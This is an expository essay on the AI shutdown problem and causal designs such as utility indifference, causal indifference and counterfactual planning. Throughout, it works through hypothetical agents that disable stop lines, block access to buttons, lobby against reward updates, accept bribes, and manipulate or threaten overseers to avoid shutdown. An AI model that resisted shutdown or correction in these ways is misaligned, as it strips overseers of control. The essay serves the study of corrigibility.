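# How a wrong world model defeats causal designs for AI shutdown

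## The shutdown problem and the causal approach to it

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that stops when its overseers (the people entitled to stop it) order it to, does not try to block or provoke the order, and otherwise does its job well. The problem arises because an agent can often achieve its goal better if it keeps running. Some proposed solutions use an edited copy of the agent's world model, the internal account of how the world works that the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The designer edits the copy, called the planning model, so that in it the agent can gain nothing by interfering with the stop signal. The agent then chooses its actions by planning in the copy.

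*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that designers can apply such methods to a reward too complex for them to understand fully. But the methods rely heavily on the world model. The edit removes the agent's reason to resist a stop only if the model correctly represents what a stop is and how the agent's actions affect it. Misspecification, an unintended mismatch between the model and the world such as a wrong variable or a missing causal link, can restore that reason.

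### Why an agent may gain by avoiding a stop

Suppose an agent has a single job and maximises a score, which is 100 if it finishes the job and 0 if it is stopped. With probability 0.3, its overseers will order it to stop, and the order travels along a line that the agent can disable. Disabling the line takes time and effort, which lowers the score by 5. If the agent leaves the line alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. If it disables the line, it is certain to finish and scores 100 − 5 = 95, so it disables the line.

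An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to reach this conclusion, only a job and a way to protect it. Disabling the shutdown mechanism is the better choice whenever the chance of being stopped, multiplied by the value of the job, exceeds the value lost by disabling it, which in this example means any chance above 5 per cent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley, 2024, *The shutdown problem*).

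An early statement of the difficulty comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The arrangement does not prevent misbehaviour. It gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Five years later Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a small formal problem with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) that meets five demands:

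1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. In every other respect it pursues its normal goal.

Giving the agent a fixed reward for being stopped helps only a little. Suppose the agent in the example can also guarantee a stop, again at a loss of 5. If the reward for a stop is below about 83, the agent still disables the line. If the reward is above about 107, the agent causes a stop. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general, and note that an agent with no other access to its button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it. The range of safe rewards narrows towards 100 as the agent loses less by interfering. The range also moves when the agent's prospects change, so a reward that was right becomes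 wrong once the agent has, in their example, won the lottery.

Penalties for tampering have a different problem because they cover only the methods the designer specifies. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a gridworld, a toy environment of tiles, where to reach its target an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If the agent is forbidden to refuse requests, its best plan includes a detour to the button. If it is rewarded for accepting them, it loops back to trigger more. The designer can also penalise pressing the button in this small world, but in a larger one the designer would have to list every way an agent might prevent a request, including ways that only the agent has noticed. Soares and colleagues add that a penalty for deception leaves the agent's motive to deceive in place and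 rewards it for seeking methods that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover.

Later proofs extend the problem to more kinds of agents. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent's preferences meet a few conditions, weaker than full expected-utility maximisation, it reliably tries to prevent a press when it prefers the unpressed outcome and to cause one when it prefers the pressed outcome. A further theorem shows that more patient agents, which care more about later steps, will give up more now to influence a press later. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar result for agents that maximise the discounted sum of a reward signal. It reports that no single signal can meet all five demands across a class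 of environments in which the agent's options include an off action and an action that rewrites its own reward.

Researchers disagree about how many real systems fit this description. *ShutdownMod* (2026) restates the usual generalisation that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, may count against staying on. The inference is weaker still for the cases that worry people most, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the agent's other goals. Thorstad's objection weakens the prediction that capable agents *will* resist shutdown, but it does not change the calculation for an agent whose score does favour finishing the job, which is the kind of agent the causal designs are meant for.

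### Observing a variable and setting it

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduces world models with a dice game. The model has three variables: a green die, a red die and the score. They can be drawn as a causal graph, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable directly affects another. In this graph, an arrow runs from each die to the score. Each node also has a rule that sets its value. The dice are random, and the score is their sum. A computer can simulate one round of the game by applying the rules in order. An agent's model of its surroundings has the same form but many more nodes, including one for the agent's own action and one for its reward.

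A player who sees a score of 12 can infer that both dice show six, so the probability of a six on the green die rises from 1/6 to 1. Someone who paints a 12 on the scoreboard learns nothing about the dice, and the probability stays at 1/6. The first case is conditioning, written P(green = 6 | score = 12). The second is an intervention, written P(green = 6 | do(score = 12)). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an intervention as a change to the model itself, in which a constant replaces the rule that normally determines a variable and every other rule stays the same. The variables with arrows into the changed variable no longer affect it, but it still affects the variables its own arrows point to.

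The distinction matters for a stop variable, which is meant to represent the stop in the world model, because overseers stop agents for reasons. An agent that assumes it has observed "no stop" can also infer that nothing has gone wrong, whereas an agent that sets the variable to "no stop" by fiat has no grounds to infer this.

### Utility indifference, which conditions on the signal

Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing a stop. The version in Soares and colleagues has three steps: the agent acts, the overseers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. Without a press, the agent's score is its normal utility U_N. After a press, it is a shutdown utility U_S plus a correction that depends on the first action a:

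f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E is the expected value. The first term gives the agent what it could have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from being stopped. The total is then E[U_N | no press; a] with or without a press, so the probability of a press drops out. In the running example the compensation for a stop is 100, so leaving the line alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100, against 95 for disabling it. The agent will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

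However, the agent will sometimes arrange for its shutdown to coincide with bad luck. Suppose that it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Watching is worth 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the toss is worth 10 conditional on "no press". The agent therefore builds the arm, and if the coin lands tails, the compensation gives it 10, as though the coin had landed heads. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and they suggested that replacing conditioning with counterfactual reasoning might fix it. It does in this case, because an intervention that sets the button to "not pressed" leaves the coin at even odds. Both options are then worth 5, so even a slight disadvantage to building the arm makes watching better.

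The other defect they found is that a utility-indifferent agent has no incentive to prepare for a stop order, and conditioning does not cause it. For example, an agent might be writing control software for heavy machinery, where software that halts the machines on a stop order costs slightly more to write. The agent will not spend the extra, however badly U_S rates machines that keep running after a stop, because the correction cancels that loss. Any repair has to make the agent care what happens if a stop comes without making it care whether one comes.

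### Causal indifference

Causal indifference does this by scoring each plan twice, under interventions that set the stop variable both ways. The idea appears in Taylor (2016), *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give it a compact form. In their notation H is the human's instruction, with H = 0 for a request to stop and H = 1 for none. R_N is the reward for the normal task and R_S a reward for shutting down properly. The agent chooses the policy, or plan of action, that maximises

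E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

To score a policy, the agent first sets H to "no request" in its model and works out how the normal task would go. It then sets H to "request", works out how well it would shut down, and adds the two results. Because the interventions fix H in both calculations, no action can change the weight of either result, so the agent has no reason to argue the overseers out of a request or goad them into one.

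In the running example, the first term is 100 for leaving the line alone and 95 for disabling it. The second term adds 0 to the first option, provided that the agent halts when told to, and at most 0 to the second, so the agent leaves the line alone.

| How the agent plans | Leave the stop line alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Planning under "no stop" | 100 | 100 − 5 = 95 |

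The second term also covers the machinery. Let R_S be a penalty of k that applies whenever the agent or anything it has built keeps running after a shutdown request. Software that ignores stop orders then lowers the policy's score by k in the second calculation. The agent therefore pays for the better software as long as k exceeds the extra cost, even if it thinks a request is very unlikely, because the formula doesn't depend on the request's probability.

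Taylor's construction approximates the intervention with a physical device. An invisible mechanism rolls a loaded three-sided die. With a very small probability, it jams the button so that nobody can press it, and with the same small probability, it pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent cannot observe the roll, and its score counts only the two rare cases. In both cases, physical force on the button makes no difference, so the agent gains nothing by pushing or guarding it.

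Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same method to a robot that hands out age wristbands at a concert and later earns reward by selling drinks to anyone wearing one. Without a correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband. A human checks the identity papers of a small share of guests, and the remedy ties the robot's reward to the result of that check. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are of age.

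Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference, with a large enough k, yields a policy that obeys stop requests and leaves the overseers properly in charge. Their proof relies heavily on the assumption that an agent with no incentive to influence the request will leave its overseers vigilant, meaning that they request a stop whenever letting the agent continue has a worse expected outcome than stopping it. The formula alone does not guarantee this vigilance. Taylor presented the design in order to criticise it, because it has side effects even when the world model is accurate.

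### A planner whose stop button does nothing

Holtman reaches a similar result in a different way, using two separate models. The "learning world" describes the agent's real situation, in which it acts, gathers observations and can be stopped. The "planning world", Holtman's name for the planning model, is a projection of the future that the agent computes from what it has learned. At each step the agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate, because if it were as accurate as the agent could make it, the agent would be an ordinary planner.

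The agent with safety interlocks has two operating modes, go and stop. In go mode it follows the plan. In stop mode it does nothing from that step on. Three events switch it to stop mode: someone presses the emergency button, a preset running time expires, or the agent's expected score in the planning world rises above a preset ceiling. The ceiling is meant to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power. The planning world has none of these interlocks. People there can still press the button, but pressing it doesn't stop the planning-world agent. A plan therefore earns no score directly for protecting the button, and the agent in the running example again compares 100 with 95.

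The two causal designs break the chain from action to stop request to reward at different points. Carey and Everitt's formula cuts the arrow into the stop request, so actions cannot influence it. Holtman's planning world keeps that arrow but removes the effects of pressing the stop button.

Holtman distinguishes the agent inside the planning world, where no interlocks exist, from the agent in the real world. Only the first pursues the reward, while the second carries out the resulting policy, whatever it is. Holtman argues that the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice the interlocks standing between it and its reward, and remove them, confuses the two. This answer is sound for an agent that really has this architecture, in which knowledge about the interlocks can affect the choice of action only through the planning world.

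Related designs still appear in current work. Hudson's design lets the agent refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty, then scores each action by its predicted value assuming the agent refuses. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting instead. In the gridworld, the direct route scores best because the agent could refuse without penalty, so a detour to the button only wastes time. The bonus then leads the agent to accept the request. Hudson notes a limit that also applies to the running example. If disabling the stop line didn't lower the agent's score, the two options would tie at 100, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the safe one.

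### Paths to value

Causal graphs make it possible to check for such incentives without any numbers. A path to value is a chain of arrows that starts at the agent's action, passes through some variable and ends at its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove, for graphs with a single decision, that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on such a path. If no path exists, either the action cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the reward, so the agent cannot gain reward by controlling it. They also prove that whenever a path does exist, some set of rules consistent with the graph produces the incentive, although others may not.

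Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make the user more predictable. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer leads to reward, which removes the incentive to manipulate the user, although the posts may still change those opinions.

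In the running example, the ordinary graph has a chain from the action through the stop to the finished job and the reward. An agent that disables the line gains 30 points through this chain. An intervention that sets "no stop" deletes the chain's first arrow. The two actions then differ only in the penalty for disabling, which runs directly from action to reward.

### What the guarantee presupposes

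All of this is true of the planning model. Whether it is true of the agent's behaviour depends on how well the model matches the world, and the proposals are fairly open about that. Everitt and colleagues list as one limit of their method that the analyst must know the causal relationships between the variables. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an agent that knows the true probabilities. Holtman concentrates on the risk of badly specified goals rather than the risk that an agent mispredicts the results of its actions, but later notes that misprediction could still defeat the interlocks if the planning world is wrong in just such a way that the best action in it damages an interlock in reality.

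For a stop signal, the correspondence has four parts. First, the stop variable must stand for the stop event, meaning what the overseers actually do or bring about when they stop the agent. An intervention changes a node in a model, so if that node represents a warning lamp, the agent plans as if it could not affect the lamp. The real stop remains on a path to value, and the agent again chooses between 70 and 95.

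The graph must also include every relevant route from the agent's actions to its overseers and its reward. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the influence it would represent does not exist. The theorem on paths to value depends on these assumptions and cannot show whether they are true.

The variable also has to keep its meaning as the agent learns. Holtman's agent can build a new planning world at every step from what it has learned so far, so the edit has to change the right part of the model each time, even after the agent starts describing its surroundings in different terms.

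Finally, the agent must have an explicit model that can be edited, and it must choose its actions by planning in that model. Holtman's agent meets this condition by design. Agents built on language models have no explicit causal graph in which an engineer could find the stop variable and cut an arrow.

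## What goes wrong when the world model is accurate

An agent can meet all four conditions and still plan with a false model, because the designer made that model false on purpose. Unlike in the real world, no action can influence the stop request in Carey and Everitt's version, and pressing the button doesn't stop the agent in Holtman's.

Unlike misspecification, this falsehood is deliberate. More data or a better learning system might correct a misspecified model, but more data cannot correct this falsehood because the agent reapplies the edit each time it plans. To isolate the problems the edit causes, suppose that the world model is perfect, so the agent knows how likely a stop is, what the overseers are thinking and where every wire runs. Any problems that remain come from the method itself, and a better world model will not reduce them.

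### Taylor's die

The clearest case is Taylor's loaded die, the physical device that approximates the intervention. Call the roll X, with X = a when the hidden mechanism jams the button and X = b when it pushes the button down, each with a very small probability ε. The agent's score is

U = q[X = a]U_N + (1 − q)[X = b]U_S

Here a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and q is a weight that Taylor sets to 1/2. The expected score is roughly ε times a weighted sum of the normal utility under do(no press) and the shutdown utility under do(press). Since ε multiplies the whole sum, it doesn't affect which plan is best, and with equal weights the agent ranks plans the same way causal indifference does.

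This agent's beliefs are all true. If ε is one in a million, the agent knows that the mechanism almost never acts. But it chooses its actions only for the two cases in a million in which the mechanism does act. In those cases, the button's position doesn't depend on what the overseers want, as it does in all the others. According to Taylor, this mismatch leads the agent to make bad bets and gives it a motive to prevent people from resisting it.

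### Bad bets

Suppose the overseers are reaching for the shutdown button, and the agent's world model correctly puts the probability of a press at 95 per cent. Someone with ordinary beliefs offers the agent a ticket that pays 100 if the button is not pressed. The ticket is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. But the agent's planning calculation weights the two outcomes equally, so the agent values the ticket at 50 and will pay up to that. If it pays 49, it loses 44 on average, and it will buy another ticket the next time the overseers reach for the button.

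The figure of 50 assumes that money counts equally in both branches of the calculation. If a unit of money adds m_N to the normal score and m_S to the shutdown score, the agent's highest price is

100 × m_N / (m_N + m_S)

If the shutdown score gives no value to money, the agent will pay almost 100, because it has no use for money after a press. If money counts nineteen times as much after a press as without one, the highest price the agent will pay falls to 5, which is correct only while the probability of a press is 95 per cent.

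Changing the weights doesn't help either. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match the 30 per cent chance of a stop in the running example, and on an ordinary day the agent would price the ticket correctly, at 70. But it would also pay 70 while it watched the overseers reach for the button, because its planning probability stays the same whatever it sees.

Losing money is mainly a competence problem, and a designer could limit it by forbidding the agent to gamble. The ban would have to cover more than wagers, because insurance policies, loans and contracts with cancellation clauses can also pay out differently depending on whether the agent is still running.

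Outsiders with money at stake are a more direct threat to the button. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, lists bribery among the remaining concerns about stop buttons, and a small bribe can be enough to sway an indifferent agent. In the running example, an agent that plans under "no stop" scores 100 for leaving the stop line alone and 95 for disabling it. If an outsider pays it 6 to disable the line, disabling scores 101 and becomes the better option. Anyone who holds a ticket on "no press" has a reason to pay. The design is still an improvement, because an ordinary planner would disable the line without a bribe, but the improvement is small where other parties care about the button.

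### Warnings that the agent ignores

The bets are one effect of a wider loss of information. An arrow in a causal graph shows that one variable influences another, but an agent can use it to infer either variable from the other. In the world model, an arrow runs from the overseers' reaching for the button to the press, so an agent that sees them reach can predict a press. The intervention removes the basis for that prediction by replacing the rule that sets the stop variable. The agent can still infer from the movement that something has alarmed the overseers, since the intervention leaves that part of the graph alone, but when it plans, it cannot use the movement as a sign that a stop is coming.

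*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post that independently reached a similar design, describes an agent that plans as if an unalterable fact of nature fixed the chance of a press at 50 per cent. The agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off once it sees the press. It will make a small sacrifice to repair a broken circuit that the button needs, which an agent certain of "no press" would have no reason to do. But if someone leaves the button on the floor, the agent won't avoid treading on it. The post now carries a note that the design is obsolete because it makes the wrong side bets.

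An agent that ignores a hand reaching for the button can do damage. Suppose it can start a chemical batch that earns 30 if it runs to the end and does 20 in harm if a shutdown interrupts it, and the shutdown reward counts that harm. When a press is 95 per cent likely, starting the batch is worth 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 20 = −17.5. But if the agent gives equal weight to a press and no press, it values the batch at 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 and starts it. Holtman's planner with safety interlocks, whose planning model has no working button, values the batch at the full 30.

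Holtman's 2020 simulations show similar waste over a longer period. They use a toy world from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2019), in which an agent with a perfect model of its surroundings runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. At first, each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's reward and each electric car adds 1. After the sixth step, the people turn against petrol cars and, in the 2020 version, use an input terminal to install a new reward function that subtracts 2 for each petrol car. The agent can delay this update by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and spending the difference on lobbying.

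An ordinary planner lobbies in this world, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the update never comes. Holtman's safety layer removes the incentive to lobby by compensating the agent for the change of reward. The agent then acts as if its current reward function will last forever, as does a counterfactual planner with an input terminal. It never lobbies, but it does not prepare for the update either. In one run, it halts production at the sixth step to build extra petrol-car machinery, and the update arrives before it can use the machinery even once. In another, the electric-car machinery will break at the tenth step unless the agent interrupts production for maintenance at the third. The agent skips the maintenance, builds electric cars for three steps after the update and then builds nothing for the rest of the run.

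Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and partly defends it. A well-run government agency keeps paying a subsidy until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know the change is coming and agree with the reasons for it. This leaves the decision with the people entitled to make it. For the maintenance problem, Holtman adds a penalty term to the reward function, and the agent then does the maintenance. But this fix depends on the designer knowing in advance what the overseers will later want to keep.

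A more general repair would let the agent estimate the chance of a stop from everything it has seen so far, then hold that estimate constant while it compares actions. With the weights at 0.95 and 0.05, it would refuse to start the batch and would pay no more than 5 for the ticket. But the agent's plans would be inconsistent over time. An hour earlier, with the chance of a stop at 30 per cent, it values the batch at 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15. Its planning model at that point treats the overseers' movements as unrelated to the button press, so the agent sees no reason to change its decision if they reach for the button. It would therefore pay to bind its later self to start the batch whatever the overseers do.

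### How people react to a stop that does not work

Bad bets and ignored warnings mostly make the agent less useful. The other problem Taylor describes gives it a reason to manipulate people. When the roll comes up a, the overseers may try to press the button and find that it won't go down. They would then try to stop the agent by other means (Taylor's example is bombs), which would lower U_N. The agent therefore prefers a plan that prevents this, perhaps by psychological manipulation. Since it cannot observe the roll, it follows the same plan whatever the result, even when the button works. The overseers could promise not to use bombs if the button jams, but Taylor considers this remedy brittle and unrealistic.

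Holtman found a related incentive in the agent with safety interlocks. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might consider threatening to kill people unless they help it. The stop button has no effect in the planning model, but the people in it still behave as real people would, because the world model describes them accurately. While they can reach the button, they are more likely to press it than to give in, so the threat is more effective if the agent first blocks access to the button.

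Some invented numbers show how this can outweigh the points lost by interfering. Suppose the agent starts with a score of 100, blocking the button subtracts 5, and a successful threat adds 40. People give in with probability 0.1 if they can reach the button and 0.6 if they can't. Threats alone give an expected score of 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 104, while blocking the button first gives 95 + 0.6 × 40 = 119. The edit removed the effect of a press on the agent, but the agent's action still affects whether people can reach the button, which changes how they behave and therefore the reward. The model describes this path correctly, so this failure differs from one where the model omits a route to the overseers.

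Holtman offers two defences. If the agent predicts that the overseers will always reach the button before it can block them, the agent no longer has reason to choose the plan. If the plan's expected score exceeds the preset ceiling, the interlock stops the agent before it takes the first step. Holtman accepts that an agent is unsafe if its plan scores high enough to be chosen but does not exceed the ceiling.

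The car factory shows the same kind of problem in a simulation. In an extended version, if the agent keeps building petrol cars for three steps after the update and further attempts to use the terminal fail, the people conclude that the system is faulty and attack the factory to disable its petrol-car machinery. The real agent obeys the update, so the attack never happens. But to work out its compensation, the agent has to calculate what it would have earned under the old reward function, so it simulates a future in which it ignores the terminal and the people attack.

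The attack makes the simulated future worth less, which reduces the compensation. Delaying the real update also delays the imagined attack, and in some runs the agent gains more from this delay than it loses by lobbying. Holtman varied the agent's lobbying power, the number of steps by which each act of lobbying delays the update. The agent lobbied at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 and below or at 1 and above. The incentive seems to disappear at high powers because the agent can also hold off the attack in the simulated future. At a power of 2 the attack comes only at the end of the run, and at 5 it never comes.

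Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer works better for the more powerful agents, but one toy world with a single form of manipulation is limited evidence. Holtman also writes that it is unclear whether designers can ever fully suppress the remaining incentive in real cases. The revised version of the 2019 paper acknowledges that an agent can provably meet all the requirements set by Soares and colleagues and still be "less corrigible than we would ideally like", where corrigible means willing to accept correction.

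As a countermeasure, a designer might edit the planning model to give the people in it powerful weapons, so that the agent expects to lose any fight and does not start one. Holtman warns that, for the agent with an input terminal, this may increase the danger in the real world. This is probably because better-armed people would do more damage in the simulated future, so the agent would gain more by putting off the update. Holtman thinks it is easier to combine this agent with the opposite edit, which removes some of the people's real weapons from the planning model so that the agent does not take them into account.

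### Two subagents with opposite interventions

Causal indifference adds its two calculations. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell instead assign each calculation to a separate subagent inside one AI. The first maximises the normal utility under do(button = unpressed), and the second maximises the shutdown utility under do(button = pressed). Either subagent can veto an action, in which case the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

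The proposal rests on three claims. First, the subagents will bet all their influence on the button, because each plans as if it were certain to win. The first subagent takes full control if nobody presses the button, and the second takes over if somebody does. Second, before the bet is settled, neither will accept an action that leaves it worse off than the default, so the AI should not, for example, build a helper that cannot be shut down. Third, neither will try to influence the button, because nothing can influence it in either planning model. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of the third claim, because bets with outsiders who use unedited models might give the subagents an incentive to try.

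In the ticket example, the first subagent is certain that the button won't be pressed, so it values the ticket at the full 100. The second is certain that the button will be pressed, so it regards the price as a pure loss and can veto the purchase, but it will do so only if its utility function gives some value to money. If it cares only about an orderly shutdown, it has no objection, and the AI may pay almost 100, just as it might under causal indifference.

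A commenter on the post objected in general terms that the AI will bet that the button is independent of the human who presses it, and will lose money to anyone who knows better. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a controllable agent may have to be inefficient in some ways, but know of no argument that this has to be one of them. They suggest adding a third subagent that uses the unedited world model and only tries to make money on the AI's internal betting market. Its trades would pull the AI's probabilities back towards the true ones. They leave open whether adding this subagent would also bring back the incentive to influence the button.

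The trader might try to disable the stop line. It can buy a "no press" ticket at its fair price of 5, and its accurate model will predict that the ticket is worth 100 if the line fails. It would therefore gain 95 from any action that disables the line. To keep the trader harmless, the designer must prevent it from influencing what the AI does. But the trader's purpose is to correct the probabilities on which the AI acts, so it must have some influence.

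Other commenters raise problems that using two subagents doesn't solve. The second subagent expects a shutdown at the next step, so it may veto any action whose benefits come later. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this depends on how the designer writes the shutdown utility, which is a fair but limited answer. Another commenter observes that both subagents depend entirely on an accurate reading of the button, yet expect the button itself to move without any ordinary cause. In their model, people can't affect the button and can only interfere with the reading, by cutting a wire or blocking a camera. Both subagents would therefore prefer the button to be in a vault, surrounded by sensors and with no humans near it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proposal gives the AI no reason to keep the button working or the operators alive.

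### Acting on a false model and believing it

Another commenter on the same post made the more basic complaint that an agent acting on false beliefs is less capable, and a good solution should not make the agent less capable. Part of Wentworth and Lorell's reply to a different comment, about how the subagents can operate while believing a contradiction, also bears on this complaint. They say the intervention belongs to the planning machinery, so the subagents act as though they believed the edited model but don't actually believe it. Holtman similarly describes the car-factory agent as systematically mispredicting the future despite having complete access to an accurate model, so the error does not come from a lack of knowledge.

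Holtman is right about the agent's beliefs, as Taylor's die shows most clearly. The agent in that example knows the true probability of everything, including the roll, but cares about very few of the outcomes. It still buys the same ticket at the same price, so the objection applies to its behavior, though not to its beliefs.

Keeping the accurate model separate still has practical advantages. If a designer had instead taught the agent that nobody would press the button, the agent could discover the mistake, and until then the error might distort its other beliefs. With an intervention, the true figure of 95 per cent remains available to any part of the system outside the planner. A further interlock could use that figure to block large purchases and new chemical batches whenever a stop is likely. If the designer leaves this interlock out of the planning model, as Holtman does with his, the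 agent has no direct reason to disable it. Such measures could make the bad bets and ignored warnings tolerable in many uses, though they would reduce performance somewhat.

They help much less with resistance, coercion and the imagined attack, because those incentives arise in the planning calculation. A perfect world model even contributes to them. If the agent believed people wouldn't react when a button or terminal stopped working, it would foresee no bombs and no attack on the factory, so it would have no reason to manipulate anyone to prevent them.

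## Intervening on the wrong variable

Bad bets and imagined attacks arise even when the designer edits the right part of an accurate model. The designer also has to find that part among the several steps of a stop. Overseers decide to stop the agent, someone reaches for a button, the button closes a circuit, a signal arrives at the agent's computer, and the computer halts. A detailed world model has a variable for each step, and in normal operation their values agree. An intervention makes them disagree because it changes one variable but not the earlier ones. The agent's incentives therefore depend on which variable the designer intervenes on.

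### From the wish to the halt

Soares and colleagues mention four ways a capable agent might avoid shutdown, which affect different parts of this chain. The agent could manipulate the programmers so that they don't press the button, physically block the button, disable the shutdown code, or build new agents without buttons. Their formal model has no wiring, only an observation that indicates a press, so the link between the press and the observation cannot fail. On a real machine, a designer has to decide whether "press" means the button going down or the signal arriving.

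The choice of variable determines which part of the chain the agent has a reason to maintain. Causal indifference scores each plan once under "no stop" and once under "stop". The "stop" calculation runs from the chosen variable to the halt, and the agent loses k points if anything along the way prevents the halt, so it has a reason to keep that part working. Breaking an earlier part changes neither calculation, so the agent has no reason to maintain that part or to break it to avoid a stop.

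| Variable the designer sets | What the agent has reason to keep working | What the agent may neglect or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers' decision to stop | Their ability to make a request, the button, the wiring, the shutdown code | What the overseers know when they decide |
| Attempt to press the button | Access to the button, the button, the wiring, the code | Also the overseers' ability to act on their decision |
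| Position of the button | The wiring and the code | Also the button and access to it |
| Signal at the agent's computer | The code | Also the wiring |
| The halt itself | Nothing | The whole chain |

The last row intervenes on the wrong variable, even though the halt is what the overseers want. If the model sets "halted" directly, the agent gets full credit for shutting down even if it has no working shutdown code. In the "no stop" calculation, the model assumes that nothing can halt the agent, so the agent also has no reason to guard against power cuts or overheating.

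An agent that plans only under "no stop", such as Holtman's, has no entry in the middle column of any row, because it never calculates what would happen if a stop came.

Judging by the table, it is better to intervene early. *Stop button*, a forum post, proposes another causal design, which intervenes early by comparing what happens if a human tries to press the button with what happens if no human tries. But early variables are harder to identify. A signal is a value in a computer's memory, whereas a decision to stop is a state of mind that the agent has to infer.

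An early intervention also doesn't protect what comes before it. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an AI can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request a shutdown. The operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and makes the right request unless manipulated. A manipulated operator may fail to request a shutdown they want. The AI gets a small bonus for manipulating, and this bonus is unrelated to avoiding shutdown.

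In this example, a causally indifferent AI manipulates the operator, which makes the operator's request unreliable, and then obeys whatever request comes. The intervention on the request removes one motive for manipulation, but any positive bonus supplies another. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down.

### An intervention on a log entry

Suppose the agent's computer writes a line in a log whenever a stop signal arrives. The log entry matches the signal in every recorded run, and the designer mistakes it for the stop variable. In the causal graph, one arrow runs from the signal to the halt and another to the log entry. The intervention sets the log entry to "no stop" and deletes the arrow into it. The arrow from the signal to the halt remains, and the signal still arrives with probability 0.3.

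The agent then compares 70 with 95, as it did without any edit, and disables the stop line. Adding the "stop" calculation from causal indifference doesn't help. The agent can get the maximum score in that calculation by halting whenever the log shows a stop, and the log never shows one after the agent has disabled the line.

Conditioning on the log entry, instead of intervening on it, would have hidden this mistake. An agent that observes "no stop" in the log can infer that no signal came, so it values leaving the line alone at 100. The log is good evidence about the signal but doesn't affect it, and only a variable's effects matter when intervening. A designer who checks the variable by its correlation with past stops will therefore approve the log entry. To find the error, the designer has to write a false entry into the log and see whether the machine halts.

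Checking whether the agent is indifferent to the chosen variable doesn't reveal the error either. Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a node if replacing the node's rule with any other rule leaves the agent's expected score unchanged. The agent is indifferent to the log entry even before the edit, because the entry lies on no path to value. A better check is to compare the agent's gain from disabling the stop line before and after the edit. In the running example, editing the right variable changes that gain from 25 to −5, while editing the log leaves it at 25.

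### A second route to the same halt

A designer can also choose a variable that causes some stops but not all of them. Suppose that the overseers stop the agent by button with probability 0.2 and by remote command with probability 0.1, and never use both. The designer sets the button to "not pressed". Leaving the remote route alone is now worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the agent, and disabling it is worth 95, so the agent still disables it, even though the edit has reduced its gain from interfering from 25 to 5. With these numbers, the agent disables any route the edit doesn't cover if that route carries more than a 5 per cent chance of a stop.

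The figure of 90 also assumes that the overseers would not change their behaviour if the button failed. In the planning model, they still want to stop the agent with probability 0.3, but the button never goes down. If the model predicts that they will use the remote command instead, the probability of a remote stop is the full 0.3, and leaving the remote command alone is worth only 70. The bombs in Taylor's example are an untreated route of this kind.

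Backup mechanisms therefore need the same treatment as the main one. Holtman recommends several redundant safety mechanisms for any powerful agent, and the planning model in that design leaves out all three interlocks. If an engineer later adds a remote power switch without updating the edit to the planning model, the switch becomes a new target for the agent.

A single intervention can cover several shutdown routes if they share a variable. If the button and the remote command both signal through the same receiver, setting the received signal to "no stop" restores the comparison of 100 with 95. This fails if the remote command cuts the power without using the receiver. The routes then share only the halt and the overseers' earlier decision. Thorstad's restatement of the shutdown problem moves toward that decision by replacing the button with a shutdown request made by any means. This covers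 the remote command, but an engineer still has to find a variable in the model that represents all such requests.

### The signal and the device that sends it

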